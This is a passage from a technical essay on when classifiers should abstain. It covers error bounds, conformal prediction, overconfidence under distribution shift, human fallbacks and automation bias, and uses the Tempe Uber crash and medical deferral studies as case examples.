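At 1 in 10,000 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 224,000 cases. The region may then contain up to 11 unsafe cases from the sample, whereas the rule of three requires only 30,000 cases but allows none. Allowing some unsafe cases suits classifiers that are good but not perfect, since a region without any unsafe test cases might be too small to be useful.

### Conformal prediction

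For each new case, conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, 1 − ε. The user first needs a measure of how unusual a case would be if it had a given label, such as its distance from the nearest known case with that label. The method tries each possible label for the new case and calculates what share of all the cases, including the new one, are at least as unusual as the new case. It keeps the labels for which this share exceeds ε.

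Suppose there are 99 calibration cases with known labels and ε is 5%. If only two of them are at least as unusual as the new case when it is labelled "hazard", the share is 3 in 100, counting the new case itself, so the method drops "hazard". If the new case is like the calibration cases, then with its true label it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the method drops the true label only about 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data.

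With two classes, the set can contain one class, both or neither. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, answer only when it contains exactly one and abstain otherwise. A set with both classes is always right and an empty one always wrong, so the remaining errors must be among the single answers. This gives the accepted error rate:

accepted error rate = (ε − P(empty)) / P(single)

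If ε is 5% and 1,000 new cases produce 10 empty sets, 600 sets with one class and 390 with both, the method should make about 50 errors. Every empty set is an error and no set with both classes can be, so about 40 errors should fall among the 600 single-class answers, a rate of 6.7%. An operator who took the method's "95% confidence" as the accuracy of those answers would be wrong. The calculation uses no labels for the new cases, so a team could repeat it on every batch in service. However, it gives only the error rate expected if the assumptions hold, and checking those assumptions requires labelled cases.

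The formula is exact only if the true label arrives after each case and the method updates itself before the next. Few systems work like that. With a fixed calibration set of h cases, the authors run the method at a lower level than ε to guarantee an error rate of ε with confidence 1 − δ:

ε̃ = ε − √(ln(1/δ) / 2h)

At 95% confidence, 500 calibration cases are too few to guarantee an ε of 5%, since the correction alone is 5.5 percentage points. To guarantee an ε of 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 150 million cases. The correction is much larger than necessary at low error rates, where an exact calculation like Geifman and El-Yaniv's requires far fewer cases.

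Coverage may also be low. In one of the paper's experiments, the classifier answered at most about 40% of the cases at any value of ε. The formula does not give separate rates for misses and false alarms, because nobody knows how many of the empty sets belong to each true class. The method can bound those rates only by assuming that there were no empty sets.

### Guarantees on average

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration cases and the cases in use are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the combined cases is equally probable. Selective risk bounds make the slightly stronger assumption that all the cases are independent draws from the same distribution. If the team collects its test images in summer and the vehicle drives in winter, both assumptions fail and the guarantees may not hold, as experiments under changed conditions confirm.

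Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average error rate across cases. Suppose a classifier answers 9,900 cases in clear weather and gets 0.5% wrong, and answers 100 in fog and gets half wrong. It makes about 100 errors in 10,000 answers, which satisfies a guarantee of 1%, but the guarantee does not protect a driver in fog.

A team can ask for a separate guarantee in each category that the system can recognise, such as fog or darkness. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe this for medical categories such as a patient's sex or age. But each category needs its own test cases. For an error limit of 1 in 10,000, the rule of three requires 30,000 answers without an error in each category, or 600,000 across 20 categories. A high error rate in a category that nobody thought of would still be hidden in the average.

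### Modules that need only modest rates

The limits on ultra-high reliability matter less if the module does not have to be ultra-reliable. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing systems so that the software needs only modest reliability. They cite British guidance for nuclear power stations, which did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate protections had to provide any further reduction in risk. Demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 representative demands, which is expensive but feasible for many classifiers.

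Suppose a system may make one dangerous error in 10 million cases. If a separate check misses only one in 1,000 of the classifier's errors, the classifier may make one error in 10,000 cases. A team could then use the rule of three to test the classifier on 30,000 cases and the check on 3,000 of the classifier's errors, instead of testing the whole system on 30 million cases.

This arithmetic assumes that the classifier and the check fail independently, and Littlewood and Strigini explain why they may not, even if separate teams build them. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one component fails, the input is more likely to be hard and the other component is more likely to fail too. Suppose both components make errors only on the hardest 1% of inputs, where the classifier is wrong once in 100 cases and the check once in 10. Even if their errors on those inputs are independent, they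 fail together on one in 1,000 of them, or one in 100,000 inputs overall. That is 100 times the permitted rate, although each component has passed its own test.

The reply is therefore strongest where the other protection works on a different principle, such as a mechanical stop or a speed limit that makes any collision survivable. Where both components are classifiers, the team has to measure how often they fail together. Showing that this rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 cases without a joint failure. If the team still cannot show that the system meets the required rate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) leave open the options of not deploying it or accepting a weaker requirement at first. They want accepting a weaker requirement to be treated as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, so that nobody has to overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

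## Whether confidence scores catch errors when conditions change

Error bounds from testing hold only while the cases in use resemble the test cases. When conditions worsen, abstention can keep the error rate among accepted answers low only if confidence scores fall on the cases the classifier gets wrong. The classifier then withholds more answers, and coverage falls. If the scores stay high while accuracy falls, the operator gets more wrong answers without warning.

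*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways conditions can change. A faulty sensor or bad weather can degrade inputs, and someone can alter them deliberately. Familiar objects can have unfamiliar features, such as people in winter clothes for a pedestrian detector trained in summer. Objects can also belong to none of the classifier's classes, like a dog crossing the road when there is no class for dogs. Any class the classifier assigns to the dog will be wrong, so it can avoid an error only by abstaining.

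### Confidence far from the training data

Many neural networks become more confident as an input moves away from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

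Scaling up an input indefinitely moves it outward in a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot re-enter one it has left, so it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the class scores change at constant but different rates, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing. The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the probability of the highest-scoring class tends to one. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical weights in that last region, which is almost always true of a trained network.

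Suppose a network classifies conditions as "clear" or "hazard" from a single sensor reading, x, which ranged from 0 to 5 in training. For readings above 3, the score for "clear" exceeds the score for "hazard" by 0.8x − 2. At a reading of 5, the difference is 2 and the probability of "clear" is 88%. If a faulty sensor returns 10, the difference is 6 and the probability is 99.8%. At 20, the probability is 99.9999%. A system that withholds answers below a threshold of 0.9 would therefore reject the answer at 5, which is within the training range, and accept the one at 20, far outside it. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant. With a constant of 2, the probability at a reading of 20 is still 99.9%.

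Pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled up without limit and the theorem does not strictly apply, but the effect still appears. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. For networks trained on four standard image sets, the median factor ranged from 1.5 to 28. After they clipped the results to the valid range of pixel values, at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence above 95%.

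Classifiers can also assign high confidence to ordinary photographs that belong to none of their training classes. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of its normal test images. The same threshold accepted 78% of a set of photographs of house numbers, which didn't belong to any of the training classes. Training the network to give low confidence on noise cut this to 12% without raising the error rate on normal images. But for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs much like the training images, the share accepted fell only from 71.5% to 71.1%. Training on noise seems to help mainly with inputs that look very different from the training data.

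### Weights that the data never tested

The Exeter group's remedy for overconfidence was to average over many models, since models that agree on the training data may disagree elsewhere. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that averaging neural networks can make predictions worse when the inputs change. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. A weight that multiplies a corner pixel therefore never affects a prediction on the training data, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Each sampled network gets a random value for that weight. Standard training, which looks for the single most probable network, sets the weight to zero because the prior peaks there.

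The random weight has no effect while the pixel is 0. Suppose the right class leads by a score of 2, which gives it a probability of 88%, and a corner pixel goes from 0 to 5. If the weight w has a standard normal prior and feeds directly into the score, the lead in each model changes by 5w. The other class now scores higher in about a third of the models, and the average probability of the right class drops to about 65%. The right class is still more probable on average, and the lower confidence might trigger a useful abstention.

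In a deeper network, the noise does not cancel out. If 5w first passes through a ReLU, negative values become zero and positive ones stay the same, so a unit that output zero in training now has an average output of 2. If that output counts against the right class, the average lead falls from 2 to 0. With many such units, the average can favour a wrong class. The pixel does not affect the standard network, which stays at 88%.

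A constant pixel is easy to remove, but the same problem arises with any fixed linear relation among the inputs. If two sensors gave identical readings throughout training, the data determine only the combined effect of their weights. Once one sensor drifts, the model multiplies the difference between the readings by a weight drawn from the prior.

Izmailov and colleagues describe a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 that was over five percentage points more accurate with Bayesian averaging than with standard training. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the Bayesian version was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the standard one. In their own tests on digits with added fog or changed brightness, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten separately trained networks stayed above 90%. Ensembles avoid such large losses of accuracy because each member's unused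 weights are close to zero. Cruder approximations to Bayesian averaging often avoid them for a similar reason, so calculating the posterior more precisely can make a classifier less robust.

The researchers also propose a prior that keeps weights small in directions in which the training inputs do not vary. It improved accuracy on most kinds of altered image, but the Bayesian network was still less accurate than the standard one on images with changed contrast. These figures all measure accuracy, and abstention could still have caught many of the extra errors if the averaged probabilities also fell, as they do in the example above.

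### Tests on altered images

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) made the first large comparison. It took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. For every method, accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated probabilities on undistorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply as the distortion got stronger. Ensembles of ten networks did best under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the gain.

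Such miscalibration invalidates any threshold computed from the relative harm of errors and abstentions. If answers with a stated probability of 90% are right only 70% of the time on blurred images, then with a threshold of 0.9, the answers that barely pass are wrong 30% of the time instead of the intended 10%. Even if the scores still rank the blurred images correctly, the team needs labelled blurred images to find the new threshold.

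*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) directly tested how well confidence scores rank errors below correct predictions. It took scores from four research fields that had rarely compared their methods and tested them on six image sets with several kinds of shift. It measured the accepted error rate averaged over all possible thresholds, which depends on both how often the classifier is wrong and how well the score separates its errors from its correct predictions. The table gives a selection of the results. The smaller networks are conventional image classifiers, and the vision transformer is a larger model pretrained on ImageNet. The distance score measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images.

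| Test images | Smaller network, highest probability | Transformer, highest probability | Transformer, distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.3% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Tissue slides, unshifted | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Tissue slides, shifted | 14.3% | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100, unfamiliar varieties of known classes | 23.0% | 7.0% | 15.8% |
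| House numbers mixed with unrelated photographs | 5.5% | 5.3% | 4.9% |

None of the newer scores beat the highest class probability across the full range of shifts. Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs were best when the new images were of something completely different, and usually worse otherwise. A more accurate classifier helped far more than a more sophisticated score. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the transformer cut the average error from 9.3% to 1.0%. Jaeger and colleagues attribute such gains to better accuracy, since the two kinds of network ranked their errors about equally well.

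Extra averaging could also make results much worse. On the shifted tissue slides, averaging 50 predictions with parts of the transformer switched off at random raised its figure from 6.3% to 30.4%. Rounding was another problem, because computers usually store these probabilities with 32 bits, which is too few to tell very high ones apart. Many became exactly 1, so no threshold could separate them. Rounding errors affected 82% of the transformer's answers on CIFAR-10. Using 64 bits lowered its average error from 0.35% to 0.10% without changing the classifier.

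### Unfamiliar things that look familiar

The class probabilities must add up to one even if the input belongs to none of the classes. An unknown bird that looks a little like a nighthawk and nothing like the other known species can therefore get a probability near one for "nighthawk". In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) took the unfamiliar images to which a classifier gave at least 90% confidence and counted how many the system's check accepted as known.

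They compared a threshold on the highest probability with their own method, EGUR-A. EGUR-A checks whether the image is close to training examples of the predicted class, whether that class fits clearly better than the other classes, and whether the image fits the overall pattern of the training data. The table also gives the share of familiar images that each method rejected.

| | Birds | Aircraft | ImageNet |
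|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability: confident unknowns accepted | 44.2% | 86.9% | 76.3% |
| Highest probability: familiar images rejected | 23.8% | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| EGUR-A: confident unknowns accepted | 19.8% | 7.1% | 33.6% |
| EGUR-A: familiar images rejected | 41.1% | 69.8% | 23.8% |

The ImageNet column is the fairest comparison because the two methods rejected similar shares of familiar images. EGUR-A accepted fewer than half as many of the confident unknowns there, but that was still a third of them. On aircraft, its figure is low, but it also rejected seven in ten familiar images, which few operators could tolerate. Chen and colleagues report that EGUR-A also beat the other methods at equal rejection rates.

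Better image features did not solve the problem. On aircraft, replacing an older network with a much stronger one raised the share of familiar images that the system accepted and classified correctly from 10% to 50%, but it also raised the share of confident unknowns accepted from 48% to 87%. The stronger network did make fewer errors on corrupted images, but those images still belonged to classes it had. Any class it assigns to an unknown type of aircraft is wrong.

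Some new inputs combine familiar parts in a new way. *What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) used computer-generated birds, where each species has a unique combination of five parts, including beak, wing and tail. The study left ten of the 50 species out of training, but the training data still included every variant of every part. The classifiers identify a bird's parts, look up the combination in an error-free table of species, and answer only if exactly one species matches.

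A standard classifier of this kind answered for 46% of the images of new species, and 93% of those answers were wrong. It had learned to infer one part from another, so if a certain beak always came with a certain wing in training, it reported that wing even when the picture showed a different one. The reported parts then perfectly matched a familiar bird. Ranking the answers by confidence did not help, since 93% of the most confident half were also wrong.

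When a separate reader examined each part in its own crop, the system answered for 52% of the images, and 0.4% of those answers were wrong. Ngo and colleagues then tested this approach on photographs of real traffic signs of types that were not in the training data. The error rate among accepted answers fell from 99.8% to 67%, which they call "still far too high". Most of the remaining errors were misread pictograms.

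### Objects that get no score

A classifier returns an output for every image it receives. An object detector returns a box, a class and a confidence score only for each object it finds. If it misses a pedestrian, there is no score for that pedestrian to compare with a threshold, and the output is the same as if the pedestrian were not there. Abstention based on the scores of detected objects cannot catch this error, which is often the most dangerous one.

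Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tried to predict such misses from the whole image. They ran YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on about 64,000 photographs with labelled people, and marked an image as unsafe if the detector missed anyone. They trained a monitor on 90% of these images. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with a description of the scene from DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and rejects the image if the two do not match. They set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone.

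On 2,693 new photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. In the images that the monitor accepted, it found 84.5%. When three standard methods for spotting unfamiliar images were used instead, the figure was only about 65%, because most of the misses were in ordinary photographs. The monitor is an improvement, but the detector still missed about 15% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. The paper does not give the share of all images rejected, so it is hard to say how often the system would need its fallback.

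A person counted as found only if the detector put a box around them with a confidence of at least 0.5. Some of the missed people may have had boxes with lower scores. Lowering the threshold would recover those people, but not the ones without any box, and it would produce more false detections.

The gain was smaller on unfamiliar kinds of image. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across the weather images and five sets of sketches, cartoons and other artwork, the average share rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion claims 85% for both familiar and new visual conditions, but its own results contradict this. The monitor also runs a second large network on each image, which adds a delay that the researchers leave to future work.

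### Groups for which abstention backfires

Abstention can fail for part of a population even when it improves average accuracy. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five data sets in which classifiers tend to rely on a misleading clue. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, many of whom may still be undiagnosed.

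A confidence threshold can harm patients who have fluid but no tube. Suppose a classifier is less accurate for these patients, and is usually confident when it misses the fluid because it treats the missing tube as strong evidence of health.

| | Fluid, no tube | All other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 100 |
| Accuracy without abstention | 60% | 90% |
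| Right answers above the threshold | 30 | 800 |
| Wrong answers above the threshold | 30 | 20 |
| Accuracy with abstention | 50% | 97.6% |

Overall accuracy rises from 87% to 94%, and a team that looked only at that figure would call the threshold a success.

In all five data sets, abstention raised average accuracy but helped the worst-served group less than evenly spread abstentions would have. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the classifier abstained more. On a set of sentence pairs, halving the share of cases the classifier answered raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next lowest group's rose from 77% to 95%. Confidence scores based on repeated runs with parts of the network switched off gave similar results.

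Jones and colleagues also trained classifiers to be about equally accurate for every group, and abstention then improved accuracy in each group. This method requires knowing the groups during training, and a team may not know them. The same problem can arise when a classifier's use changes. If a hospital started using the X-ray classifier to screen people without a diagnosis, most of its cases would be patients without tubes.

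### Detecting the change separately

Engineers who accept these results can still defend abstention by adding a check that does not depend on the classifier's confidence, such as SafeML, which compares incoming data with the training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses SafeML to check traffic sign recognition in a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow one another closely. Its version measures the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, the values in one set must move to match those in the other. If every pixel becomes 30 units brighter, the distance is 30.

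The program then repeatedly draws random samples to find how often a distance this large would arise by chance. Under the paper's formula, it flags the image if that chance is 1% or less for red, green or blue. The vehicle then stops relying on the sign reader and switches to a simpler form of cruise control. If the calculated chances are accurate, the three colour tests together could flag up to 3% of normal images. At ten images a second, that could mean a false alarm about every three seconds, so a real vehicle would have to combine several results before reacting. Arshadizadeh and colleagues demonstrate the design in a simulated platoon and focus on its potential to improve safety rather than on real-time performance. Such a simulation helps check how the parts work together, but it is weak evidence of how the design would perform on real roads.

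Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, provide better evidence on what such detectors add. They predicted deaths in hospital using data from 21,139 intensive care stays, and compared ensembles with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct patient records and reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly. To imitate a faulty sensor or a typing error, they multiplied one measurement by 10 or 1,000. On average, the ensembles became more certain about the corrupted records, much as the theorem on ReLU networks would suggest. Only the autoencoder reliably detected them.

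The researchers also left whole groups of patients out of training, such as emergency admissions or people with a particular disease. For most groups, the ensembles' predictions were no less certain than for ordinary patients. But they were less certain for emergency admissions, where the predictions were relatively poor, and confident for planned admissions, where they were good. The autoencoder was better at detecting unfamiliar patients, yet withholding the cases it scored as most unusual slightly worsened the ranking of the remaining patients by risk, since some very sick patients are unusual but easy to classify.

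The two checks therefore serve different purposes, and a system may need both. Ferreira and colleagues similarly argue that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. They want engineers to judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches. The Florence group's tests support that view, since input checks withheld many correct answers about new kinds of network attack.

Another defence is a classifier whose confidence falls with distance from the training data. The Exeter group's distance-weighted nearest-neighbour model does this, and Hein and colleagues prove a similar result for radial basis function networks, which compute each class score from the input's distance to the training cases. With two classes and typical settings (a decay rate of 1 and total weights of 10), the theorem guarantees that the probability stays within five percentage points of one half for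 any input more than 2.2 units from every training case. This rules out extreme confidence about a sensor reading of 20, but it helps less with an unknown aircraft that looks like a known one. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests, the distance score did worse than the plain probability on most shifts other than a switch to completely unrelated images.

The simplest defence is to limit the conditions in which the system operates. A vehicle maker might allow a sign reader to work only in daylight and dry weather, and enforce this with a clock, a light sensor and a rain sensor. The tissue slides suggest how much such limits can help, since the smaller network's average error was 1.0% on slides like those in training and 14.3% on shifted ones. But the limits cover only conditions that somebody listed and the vehicle can measure, so they wouldn't rule out an overturned truck blocking the road on a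 dry, bright day.

### A test for one system

Published averages come from other classifiers and other data, so a team has to test its own system. The team first freezes the classifier, any separate detectors and all the thresholds. It then collects labelled cases for each condition identified in its hazard analysis, such as fog, glare or a dirty lens, and counts the confidently wrong answers in each. People or independent sensors should supply the labels, so that objects the system missed count as errors.

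If the error rate among accepted answers stays below the limit in fog, the system is protecting its users there, even if it withholds most of its answers. The team can check whether the confidence score contributes to this by comparing that rate with the error rate on all foggy cases. If the two are the same, the score does no better than withholding answers at random. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the rule of three requires 3,000 answers without an error, which at 40% coverage means about 7,500 cases for fog alone.

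To estimate how well its approach copes with conditions that nobody listed, the team can keep one condition out of all training and tuning, test on it, and repeat this for each condition. The precision of this estimate depends mainly on the number of conditions, so more images per condition add little. If the system passes in all ten, and these are a fair sample of the new conditions it will meet, the 95% upper bound on the share of new conditions in which it would fail is still 26%. To lower that bound to 1%, the system would have to pass in about 300 conditions without a failure.

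## What happens to the cases the classifier declines

A classifier can pass a test in fog by withholding most of its answers, but someone or something still has to handle those cases. The residual error rate does not include the mistakes this fallback makes. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence estimates in medical AI, concludes that deferral "does not remove error but relocates it".

### Adding the fallback's mistakes

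If the system acts on every answer that passes the threshold, the expected number of harmful errors is

harmful errors = residual errors + abstentions × fallback failure rate

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 cases a year, makes 10 residual errors and abstains 1,000 times, and the fallback fails on 1% of the cases it gets. The fallback adds 10 errors, so the total is 20. The team then chooses a stricter threshold, which halves the residual errors to 5 but doubles the abstentions to 2,000. The fallback now adds 20 errors, which raises the total to 25, so the stricter threshold has made the system as a whole less safe.

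The stricter threshold prevents 5 errors but adds 1,000 abstentions, so it helps only if the fallback fails on fewer than 0.5% of the extra cases. Abstaining on any single case reduces harm only if the fallback is less likely than the classifier to get it wrong. This is Chow's rule with the fallback's failure rate as the error probability above which the classifier abstains.

The example assumes that the fallback's failure rate stays the same however many cases it receives. If doubling the abstentions leaves reviewers less time for each case and their failure rate rises to 2%, the total is 45. The team also can't estimate the failure rate from the reviewers' record on ordinary cases, because the classifier tends to decline the hard ones.

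### Cases that are hard for people too

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, measured how well people handle declined cases. The task was to tell whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. On the images used to tune the system, individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. The researchers set the model to defer on about 1% of images, then showed 80 of the deferred images to 198 people recruited online. When people knew only that the model had deferred, they were right 61.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

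A planner who estimated the fallback's failure rate from the volunteers' record would have put it at 3.9%, about a tenth of the rate in the experiment. Part of the gap arose because the recruits had only brief training and because the researchers chose the 80 images so that the model was right on exactly half. But even on the images the model got right, people who did not see its prediction were wrong about a third of the time, and on the rest they did no better than chance.

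People corrected about half of the model's wrong answers and replaced about a third of its right answers with wrong ones. Deferring images to one of these people would therefore have added errors if the model would have been right on more than about 60% of those images.

Deferral works better when people and the model find different cases hard. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early liver fibrosis. A program that decided when a radiologist was needed reduced radiologist assessments by between 73.7% and 92.0%.

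### What to tell the reviewer

Bondi and colleagues also varied what they told people about the model. For some images they said nothing, and for others they revealed that the model had deferred, what it had predicted, or both. Accuracy was 58.4% with no information, and telling people only that the model had deferred raised it by 3.5 percentage points. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image. Revealing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. Correct predictions helped a little, but people already tended to agree with those, so wrong predictions could change more answers.

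The advice to announce the abstention and hide the prediction did not work as well in a medical experiment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them, and each condition called for its own treatment. Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians either to see all the AI's predictions or to have the harmful ones replaced with a message that the model "defers to you".

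The table covers the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction. About 89% of those predictions were wrong.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Abstention removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Using the clinicians' unaided miss rate of 31% in a safety case would give an estimate of 310 missed treatments per 1,000 declined cases that needed treatment, but the actual number might be 420.

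Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the model's abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, or gave more weight to the conditions that did show a score. This would explain the difference from the Serengeti experiment, where each image required only one judgement and there were no other scores beside the blank. A warning may not be enough to prevent the effect, since the clinicians had to confirm beforehand that an abstention gave no information about the diagnosis, and were asked to rate every condition.

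Experience with decision-support software may help more. Among clinicians who had used it before, the miss rate under abstention was only 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points for the others. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue could account for some of the overall effect. On the other hand, the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and no real classifier could select its errors so well.

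### Reliance on the answers it gives

In many hospitals, a clinician also reviews the cases that the classifier answers, so its errors cause harm only if the clinician misses them. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, weakens this protection. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians made wrong treatment decisions 38% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when they saw predictions that were mostly wrong. At those rates, a clinician would miss about 50 of every 100 confidently wrong answers, instead of 38.

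People follow the model most when they are unsure. In the Serengeti experiment, showing the prediction raised agreement with the model by 11.6 percentage points when people had low confidence in their own judgement and by 4.5 points when they had high confidence. The classifier's errors therefore mislead reviewers most on cases that the reviewers also find hard.

Abstention could increase over-reliance. An operator who knows that the system withholds doubtful answers has good reason to trust the rest, and if only one in 900 of those is wrong, checking them all carefully is tedious and rarely finds an error. The clinicians' experiment can't show whether this happens, because its abstaining system withheld every wrong prediction. Training may not prevent over-reliance. *OmniMed-Jev* cites a 2026 study by Qazi and colleagues in which biased or overconfident output made clinicians less accurate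 even after a course in AI literacy. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini also warn of the opposite mistake, in which clinicians disregard a system that could have helped them.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test vehicle driven by Uber's experimental automated system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data. The table summarises that reconstruction, published in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

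| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
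| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's path |

The system tracked her until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the system predicted her path without using her earlier positions. As a result, it repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object, although she was walking steadily across the road. When a vehicle or bicycle label lasted long enough for the system to predict movement, the predicted path ran along the lane she was in.

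At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system recognised an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". Uber had introduced the delay because false alarms might cause needless violent manoeuvres. It gave the system time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. With 0.2 seconds left, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and it was not designed to brake hard merely to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead. The vehicle hit the pedestrian at about 63 kilometres per hour.

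The delay removed most of the remaining benefit of braking. When the delay began, the vehicle was travelling at about 70 kilometres per hour, roughly 22 metres from impact. Braking then at the system's limit of seven metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 kilometres per hour, if the brakes had taken full effect at once. In the last 0.2 seconds before impact, the same braking could have reduced the speed by only about 5 kilometres per hour.

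The object's class changed several times in four seconds, which showed that the system could not classify it reliably. The label "other" was a kind of abstention, but the system responded to it by assuming that the object would stay where it was, which is dangerous when an unidentified object is near a traffic lane. It would have been safer to slow down, or at least to keep the object's recorded movement when its label changed. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep this record and also allowed it to brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision.

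The fallback was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing causes. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also said that prolonged distraction like hers is a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from supervising a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test vehicles.

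The Volvo's own emergency braking could have served as another fallback, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with this braking active. It avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 kilometres per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

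Uber had recordings from inside its vehicles that could have shown how weak the human fallback was, but it rarely used them to check on its operators. The recording from that trip showed the operator looking down towards the phone for 34% of the driving time. If that was typical, she would have been looking away at the start of about a third of sudden emergencies.

### Setting the threshold for the whole system

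Defenders of abstention can reply that a team should measure the fallback's failure rate and choose the threshold that minimises total harm. The best evidence that teams can do this comes from breast screening, because screening programmes record what radiologists decide and which cancers are found later.

CoDoC, a system from Google, uses past cases to learn the AI scores at which clinicians are more often right than the AI, and it defers to clinicians at those scores. Compared with double reading by radiologists in the UK, it reduced false positives by 25% at the same rate of missed cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested CoDoC on past decisions, so no clinician was reacting to a notice that the AI had deferred. Google DeepMind (2023)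 describes the medical setting as "hypothetical".

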